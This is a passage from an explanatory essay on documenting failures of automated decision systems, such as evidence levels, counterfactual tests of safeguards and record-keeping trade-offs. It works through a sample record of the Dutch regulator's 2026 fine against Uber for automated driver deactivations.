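**System and version.** *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends giving the exact version of both the model and the system around it, and having developers keep a log of changes. For public decisions, the record also needs the version of the statute. Nobody updated the Australian software when the law changed in April 2022, so its version number would not have shown that anything had changed.

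**Chain of authority.** The AI Incident Database lists who built a system and who operated it. A failure record also needs to name the official whose legal power they were using, because that person could have stopped the decisions. A job title is usually enough to identify the official.

**Safeguard.** An investigator should describe what happened before explaining it. In the Australian case, the record would set out the officer's duty to consider whether to cancel beside the automatic cancellation, so any reader could see the gap. If the record contained only the phrase "inadequate human oversight", readers would have to take the investigator's word for it.

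**Numbers.** A record needs to count decisions and people separately because the totals can differ, as when 985 cancellations affected 964 people. Sidhu and colleagues propose a reporting template in which the reporter marks each figure as known, estimated or unknown. Without that mark, a blank space for appeals could mean either that there were none or that nobody counted them. The record also needs to give the number of appeals and the total number of decisions alongside the number of reversals, because a reversal rate covers only the cases that people appealed.

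**Dates.** Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's template has a field for an incident's "end date" but doesn't define the term. In the Australian case, the cancellations stopped in July 2024, people were still receiving compensation in December 2025, and the power to cancel is due to return in early 2027. Any of these could be taken as the end of the incident. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that a remedy should fix both the outcome and the rule behind it, so a record should have separate entries for the date when people got their money back and the date when the operator repaired the fault.

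Recording the dates separately lets a reader see who was slow. The Australian fault went unnoticed for about 17 months, and the department then took ten months to pause the cancellations and another eleven to begin writing to the people affected. Better audits would have helped find the fault sooner, but only a faster decision by the department could have shortened the ten months it took to pause the cancellations.

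The entry for detection should also explain how the failure was discovered. *FLARE-AI* (2026) compares existing report forms and includes the method of discovery among the items a form may cover. A reader who knows that lawyers found the Australian fault by chance will suspect that similar faults remain undetected.

**Operator's answer.** The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* expects an operator to cover what happened, why it happened, what it has done for those affected, and how it will prevent a repeat. In one of its examples, a security robot made by Knightscope ran into a 16-month-old boy at a Californian shopping centre in 2016. The company apologised and described its robots' sensors and their 25,000 miles without a reported incident, but it gave little detail about prevention. A record should give each of the four points its own space, because readers of a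 single block of text can miss such a gap among reassuring details.

If the operator doesn't reply, the investigator should write down when she asked and what she sent, and should not treat the silence as an admission. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of 962 incidents, found that whether anyone responds depends heavily on who built the technology, who was harmed and how badly, and that having an identifiable responsible party doesn't necessarily bring more accountability.

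A rigorous record includes its limits. The record of the Australian failure does not establish that all 964 people would have kept their payments. A record about nH Predict, the software in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, would not establish how often the software is wrong. Atherton and McGregor warn that calling a system "implicated" in a harm doesn't mean that it was the only cause or that its developer broke the law, and this warning applies to almost every case.

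Missing documents belong here too. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which proposes a way to code AI incidents for insurers, has one column for the evidence that is publicly available and another for the evidence still needed. An investigator should also name whoever holds the missing item. "No review times available" sounds like a fact of nature, whereas "Cigna has the review times and has not released them" tells a court what to order. (That example is hypothetical, since some of Cigna's times did leak.)

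**Corrections.** First accounts are often wrong, as OpenAI's was after the Medicare breach. Someone who finds only the corrected version can't understand why the minister's briefing rated the incident "low impact". Sidhu and colleagues propose linking an initial report, follow-ups and a final report under one number. The investigator should keep the old versions, mark what changed, and tell anyone known to have used the earlier text.

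### Grading each claim

Atherton and McGregor tell the AI Incident Database's editors to keep allegations apart from established facts. They are right, but cases that pass through newspapers, regulators and courts over several years need more than two categories. Five levels are enough for most of these cases.

| Level | Meaning | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged | A party to the dispute claims it | Reading a judge's refusal to dismiss the case as a finding |
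| Reported | A journalist or researcher has looked at evidence for it | Counting five articles based on one investigation as five sources |
| Admitted | The operator accepts it | Treating a settlement as an admission |
| Found by an authority | A court, regulator or other official body has examined it and reached a conclusion | Stretching the finding to questions the body left open |
| Upheld on appeal | A higher body has confirmed it | Assuming that the higher body re-examined the facts |

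A rigorous record assigns a level of evidence to each claim rather than to the whole case. Cigna admits that it uses the PxDx software. ProPublica reported that the company's doctors signed denials without opening patients' files, which Cigna disputes. A lawsuit alleges that Cigna broke California law. An outside reviewer found that Nick van Terheyden's test was justified. Labelling the whole case "reported" would make the lawsuit's main claim look stronger than it is and the reviewer's finding look weaker.

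Procedural rulings are the hardest to record accurately, because headlines often make them sound like verdicts. In the Workday case, the court has let claims of discrimination continue, which means roughly that they could succeed if the facts are as the plaintiffs describe them. The claim that Workday's tools discriminated is therefore still "alleged", but a court ruling now supports the separate claim that a vendor can share liability.

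The levels show how far institutions have acknowledged a claim, which is not quite the same as how likely it is to be true. A leaked log can be better evidence than a press officer's admission. Courts also make mistakes, as the High Court did over the South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. A careful record therefore includes the evidence alongside the level, much as OHCHR has recorders store their sources and note how thoroughly they verified them. When a higher court overturns a finding, the investigator changes the level and notes the change under corrections.

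### Would a working safeguard have changed the outcome?

A safeguard can fail and a person can be harmed without the failure having caused the harm. Under Atherton and McGregor's "but-for" test, editors judge whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The test works well for deciding whether a case belongs in a database about AI, but it doesn't show whether a failed safeguard caused the harm. The software plainly stopped payments to the 964 Australians, but they needed to know whether an officer with a free choice would have continued the payments.

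The investigator should imagine that the software was the same but the safeguard had worked. She first writes down the minimum the law required of the safeguard, because every failure looks decisive when compared with a perfect safeguard. She then asks what would have happened to the person, and when.

The timing can matter even if the result doesn't change. Mr Brandt, who hid a job from the housing agency, would have lost his allowance anyway, but at least fourteen days later and with a warning. That might have given him enough time to find another way to pay the rent. Ms Adler would have used the same fourteen days to explain that the job wasn't hers, and would probably never have lost a payment.

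When several safeguards fail at once, testing them one at a time can mislead. One officer at the agency approves a suspension every 24 seconds and sees only names and scores. To review a case, she would need both the file and the time to read it, so fixing either defect alone would seem to make no difference. An agency could use this to argue that nothing was wrong. The investigator therefore also has to consider what would have happened if both defects had been fixed.

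An investigator can estimate a failure's effect on a large group by having a sample of the decisions made again. Suppose independent officers redo a random 100 of the month's 600 suspensions, giving each household fourteen days to answer and applying the law properly. Suppose they would have kept paying 30 of these households. Then about 180 of the 600 households lost their allowance because of the failure, or between 130 and 230 given the sample size. The officers should not see the software's scores, because they may simply follow them.

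This gives a number but not a list of names. It also works badly after a long delay, because people throw away payslips and forget dates. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues' *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about cause and extent is unavoidable. "Cannot tell" is therefore an acceptable answer, but the investigator should explain why. If the operator never recorded the facts needed to tell, that is a good reason not to make the affected person prove her case, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman argued for the 964 Australians.

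### Cost, privacy, privilege and records written to look good

There is some evidence about the side effects of record-keeping. For *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of the 58 thought the change was positive. But 23 of the 100 had seen colleagues resist or evade record-keeping. The researchers recruited people through an online panel, most with no more than five years' experience, and asked about record-keeping in general. The survey is therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

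Decision records take time to write. If an officer needs ten minutes for the answers that software can't fill in, the housing agency's 600 monthly suspensions take 100 hours, which is a lot for a small office. But the law already requires an officer to have reasonable grounds before she suspends anyone, and writing down grounds she already has is quick. The ten minutes are a burden mainly for an agency that didn't plan to have its officers work out those grounds. A failure record takes longer to write, but an operator writes one for each fault, not for each decision, and can begin with the basic facts and add the rest later.

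Privacy is a more serious problem, because a detailed record of who lost benefits is a list of people in difficulty. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes work out identities even after an organisation has replaced the names with codes. A public failure record can usually omit names, since it consists mostly of counts and dates. OHCHR also leaves the victim's name out of its minimum data, though it wants the name included where possible. The operator still has to keep a confidential list, or nobody will be able to find and repay the people affected. Where a group is very small, the public version can give "fewer than ten" instead of the exact number.

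Staff also have privacy interests. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 47% of respondents said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one described an "Orwellian feeling". An officer who expects her manager to count her entries has a reason to write what the manager likes. Operators could reduce this incentive by keeping the records out of performance reviews, though an investigator who suspects that officers check decisions in name only will need at least some data on how individual officers work.

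To keep a failure record out of court, lawyers may advise an operator to write nothing, or to route every investigation through them so that it falls under legal privilege, the rule that protects confidential communication between a client and a lawyer. The details differ between countries, but privilege generally protects the advice and not the underlying facts. An operator can record how many payments it stopped, and when, without revealing what its lawyers thought. It can also usually give the date it asked for advice. In the Australian case, the Ombudsman could publish such dates, and they were enough to show that the department had waited.

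The operator still has a reason to stay silent. Legislators could require the basic fields and leave the operator's analysis of its own mistakes protected.

The hardest objection to answer is that people will write records to look good. Brandes says the survey contains accounts of falsified records, which slightly overstates what the paper reports. Chappidi and colleagues mention falsification as one of several things that staff might do. The closest example is an account of bulk changes before an audit, which the respondent attributed to performance targets.

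No form can prevent false records, because a false record can pass every check. An auditor could catch some of them with little effort by searching a whole year's records for identical wording. If an agency gives 600 households the same reason, word for word, it probably hasn't considered each case individually. Brandes found the same text about how to challenge a decision in all five sample records supplied with his own format, although their subjects were as different as a dataset label and a piece of software.

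The auditor can also copy the records on dates nobody knows in advance. If staff alter the records for the audit in June and restore them in July, they will have to explain why the June version differs from the copies taken in May and August.

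## A worked record: Uber's driver deactivations

Uber's drivers find passengers through its app, so they earn nothing through it while their accounts are deactivated. In August 2026 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, fined Uber €824,990,000 for leaving deactivation decisions to software. Uber has appealed and disputes some of the facts, and neither side seems to have published the full decision.

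An investigator therefore has to start from official summaries. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, dated 8 October 2026, gives the findings and the status of the appeal. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) gives the account of the French regulator, which received the original complaint and worked with the AP throughout. Paganini's *When the Algorithm Fires You* (2026) quotes the AP's own statement at length. Reuters saw the decision, and its report, carried by CNA, has the most detail on Uber's defence.

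### From a flag to a closed account

According to the AP, Uber's software tracked how drivers drove and how customers rated them. It temporarily deactivated accounts that it flagged for suspected fraud. Reuters gives two examples of suspected fraud: taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare, and accepting a trip without intending to complete it. A low customer rating could also lead to a temporary deactivation, or a permanent one if the rating stayed low.

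Public accounts don't give the rating threshold or explain how the software recognised fraud, so it may have used machine learning, fixed rules or both. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made by software alone, whichever method it uses.

| Field | Claim | Source | Level of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Software tracked driving and ratings, and deactivated accounts automatically | AP statement in Paganini | Found by an authority |
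| Chain of authority | Uber B.V. in Amsterdam and Uber Technologies Inc. in San Francisco are responsible | CNIL | Found by an authority |
| Safeguard | No person took part when the software suspended drivers for suspected fraud | CNIL | Found by an authority |
| Safeguard | The software deactivated some drivers permanently for low ratings | European Data Protection Board | Found by an authority; Uber denies it |
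| Safeguard | Uber told drivers too little about automated decisions | European Data Protection Board | Found by an authority |
| Numbers | 171 French drivers complained | European Data Protection Board | Reported |
| Numbers | Uber deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021 | Uber, in CNA | Alleged |
| Dates | The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022 | European Data Protection Board | Found by an authority |
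| Dates | Uber has stopped the violations | European Data Protection Board | Found by an authority |
| Operator's answer | Suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief | Uber, in CNA | Alleged |
| Operator's answer | Uber never automated a permanent deactivation | Uber, in CNA | Alleged |

None of these claims can reach the top level, "upheld on appeal", until a court rules. On 8 October, the official position was that Uber had appealed and no court had made a final decision. Other cases are a poor guide to the outcome. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade outlet, cites an analysis of €7.1 billion in GDPR fines, of which close to 40% by value had been annulled or was still under challenge. That figure combines appeals that companies won with undecided ones.

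The record also needs the text of Article 22 as it stood from 2018 to 2022. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new version. Under that version, as PPC Land describes it, a company could make a decision by automated means alone even if a person could have made it. Someone who later checked Uber's conduct against the new version might wrongly conclude that it had been lawful.

### "Never" and "no longer"

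In its statement, the AP said of the deactivations, "There was no human assessment here." According to CNA, Uber said it had never automated a decision to deactivate someone permanently. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* includes this denial, but adds that Uber told DutchNews it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which suggests it once did. Both versions of Uber's answer are journalists' paraphrases, so the difference may be loose wording. An investigator should record both and ask Uber which one it stands by.

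Either way, Uber's denial covers only permanent deactivations. In these reports, Uber says that temporary suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, but doesn't say that a person approved each one. That omission doesn't change the level of evidence for the claim that the suspensions were automated. Uber may well argue on appeal, though, that a short suspension affects a driver too little for Article 22 to apply.

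CNIL's summary counts against Uber's argument, because a driver with a blocked account can't give rides or earn money. If a driver usually makes €120 a day and gets his account back after three days, he has lost €360, even if a reviewer then finds that he did nothing wrong. A court would need to know how long the suspensions lasted to judge Uber's argument, but Uber has said only that they were "usually brief".

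Drivers had already brought similar cases themselves in Amsterdam's courts. In 2021 the district court rejected a claim that Uber had dismissed drivers by software, but it did find automated decision-making in a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. *Uber 'Robo-Firing' Case Dismissed, Ola Faces Algorithmic Deduction Inquiry* reports that the drivers' campaigner James Farrar stressed that the Uber ruling applied to one set of cases and that many others were outstanding. He thought the Ola ruling was closer to what Uber had done in those. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human review had been nominal in some of Uber's deactivations, so the 2021 headline no longer gives the correct result.

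The 2023 ruling shows that Uber's "never" could be literally true and still not help it. An employee who only clicked to confirm each permanent deactivation would be a nominal reviewer, and a court could still hold that the software decided. The AP, however, found no human involvement at all. If Uber can produce logs of who reviewed each case and when, it will have a good answer to that finding as worded, and the AP would probably have to argue that the reviews were nominal.

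The record should link to the Amsterdam rulings but keep them separate. The rulings concern particular drivers and Uber's grounds for dismissing them, so they can't establish what happened to every driver with a low rating.

It is also unclear how many accounts a proper review would have saved. A reviewer could have checked a suspicious detour against a list of closed roads. To judge a low rating, she would have needed the customers' comments and the driver's reply as well as the average score.

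### What Uber told its drivers

The AP found that Uber did not sufficiently inform drivers about automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board lists this as a breach of Article 13, which sets out what a company must tell people when it collects their data. At least part of the finding therefore concerns information that drivers should have had before any suspension.

Some press accounts differ from the official summaries. The Straits Times' *Ride-hailing giant Uber fined $1.2 billion for suspending driver accounts* says that Uber deactivated accounts without informing the drivers, which suggests that they received no message at all. The official summaries don't say that. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) adds a breach of Article 14, which covers data that a company gets from someone other than the person concerned. Article 14 would fit customer ratings, but the European Data Protection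 Board doesn't list it.

These accounts also don't reproduce any message that Uber sent to a suspended driver. Without one, an investigator can't tell whether the driver learned which trip caused the suspicion, or where and by when he could object.

The official summaries do not confirm that drivers lacked adequate opportunities to challenge decisions. *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (Biçer, 2026) reports this, attributing it to the Dutch broadcaster NOS, and the OECD monitor's entry makes a similar claim. The summaries describe only the automated decisions and the poor information. The full decision may discuss appeals, because Article 22 includes a right to contest some automated decisions, but the claim should stay at "reported" until someone can read the decision.

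Uber says its policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions. As Paganini notes, the appeal will have to determine whether these protections existed between 2018 and 2022 or came later.

### 126 deactivations and 171 complainants

Uber calls the fine disproportionate partly because few drivers were affected, and cites the 126 it deactivated across Europe for low ratings in 2021. *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*, the AP's statement on an earlier fine, reports that about 120,000 drivers worked for Uber in Europe at the time of those infringements. If the number was the same in 2021, Uber deactivated about one driver in 950 for low ratings that year. The fine comes to roughly €6.5 million for each of the 126 drivers.

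But the figure covers only one of the five years and one of the two grounds. It seems to leave out every temporary suspension for suspected fraud, which could easily be the larger group. Uber also hasn't said how many of the 126 a person reviewed. Its own account implies that a person reviewed all of them, in which case the figure doesn't measure how many drivers the software suspended alone.

The number of complainants can't be used as a count of deactivated drivers. The complaint concerned poor information and the transfer of personal data outside the EU as well as automated deactivations, so a driver could have joined it without ever losing his account. CNIL received it in 2020 from the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, which added to it in 2021. The Next Web describes the French drivers as people Uber had suspended for suspected fraud. That may be true of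 many of them, but CNIL's summary doesn't support it for all.

Sources differ slightly even on the number of drivers. CNIL gives more than 170 and the European Data Protection Board 171, while the law firm Taylor Wessing gives 172 in its account of an earlier fine that arose from the same complaint. The difference is harmless as long as nobody records these figures as separate groups of drivers.

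### How the dates and the place went wrong

The OECD monitor's machine-written entry places the suspensions in the Netherlands between 2020 and 2022. The AP's statement and the European Data Protection Board both give 2018 to 2022, and CNA's version of the Reuters report describes European incidents in those years.

The wrong years probably came from early news reports. The Straits Times, Biçer and The Next Web all give 2020 to 2022. So does Realtid's *Uber får miljardböter för avstängda förare*, a Swedish article that credits Reuters. Reuters may have published those years first and changed them after the AP confirmed the decision later the same day, in which case several of these reports repeat a single Reuters mistake.

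Those articles explain that the AP handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. None of them places the suspensions in the Netherlands. The monitor's software seems to have recorded the regulator's country as the drivers'. A driver whom Uber suspended in Lyon in 2019 could conclude from the entry, for two separate wrong reasons, that the decision did not concern him.

The start and end of the period are also uncertain. The GDPR has applied only since May 2018, so the start may reflect when the law began to apply rather than when Uber switched the software on. According to IO+, Uber says it discontinued the practices years ago, but none of the official summaries gives a date for the repair.

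The fine has several dates. The AP made the decision on 17 August and confirmed it on 21 August, which PPC Land gives as the date the fine was imposed. CNIL published its account on 24 August, and the European Data Protection Board published its own on 8 October. A database that treats each of these dates as a separate event could record the same fine four times.

Realtid also traces all four of the AP's fines against Uber to the French complaint, but the first, for €600,000, dates from 2018, two years before CNIL received that complaint. By Realtid's own account, that fine was for reporting a data breach late. Official pages contain errors too. CNIL's English text describes the deactivations for low ratings as "temporary deactivation and definitional", where "definitional" is almost certainly a mistranslation of the French *définitive*, meaning permanent. A reader who missed this error would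 not learn that CNIL describes some of these deactivations as permanent, which Uber disputes.

### How the AP arrived at the amount

Press accounts differ on how the fine was calculated. Reuters reports that the Dutch data protection authority (AP) calculated it as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025. ABC Color's *Países Bajos multa a Uber con 825 millones por violar los derechos* (2026) describes the criterion as up to 4% of worldwide turnover. TaxiPoint's *Uber fined nearly €825million over automated driver account blocking* presents 4% as the maximum a regulator may impose. PPC Land and IO+ put the fine at 1.85% of turnover.

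These accounts are consistent if the legal limit is kept separate from the actual fine. Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion, so a 4% limit allows a fine of up to €1.78 billion. The actual fine is 46% of that limit, or 1.85% of turnover. This percentage doesn't show that the AP chose a rate of 1.85%, or how it weighed the seriousness of the violations, so the record should leave the method for setting the fine blank.

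The AP's summary also doesn't divide the fine between the automated decisions and the poor information. If a court accepted Uber's account of permanent deactivations and upheld the rest, nobody outside the case could say how much of the €824,990,000 should remain.

### The fields that stay empty

Four of the most useful numbers are missing from the public accounts.

| Empty field | Who could fill it | What to watch for |
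|---|---|---|
| Total automated deactivations, 2018–2022 | Uber, from its logs; the AP, if it obtained the total | One driver may have lost his account several times |
| Appeals by drivers | Uber, from its support records | A message asking what happened may or may not count as an appeal |
| Reversals | Uber | An account may reopen because a suspension ran out |
| Drivers compensated | Uber, or a court that awards damages | A payment may settle a different claim |

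The reversals will be the hardest to count. A temporary suspension can end without anyone reversing the decision, unlike a refused insurance claim that the insurer later pays, so the number of reopened accounts would greatly overstate how often drivers won. Uber would have to find out why each account reopened, and its logs may not contain the reason.

A low number of appeals would not prove that drivers accepted the decisions. According to PPC Land, the AP found that nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them, and Uber's drivers were probably no better informed.

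The fine doesn't compensate any driver. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped the French drivers obtain data about decisions affecting their work, is preparing a class action for compensation, according to CNA. If a court hears the case, it may order Uber to disclose the missing numbers. The AP could act sooner by publishing its decision with personal data and genuine trade secrets removed.

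An investigator can also write to Uber now and ask for the number of deactivations by year, country and reason, with temporary and permanent cases listed separately. She should also ask Uber to preserve the logs, since the oldest incidents go back eight years and a company may delete records it no longer needs.
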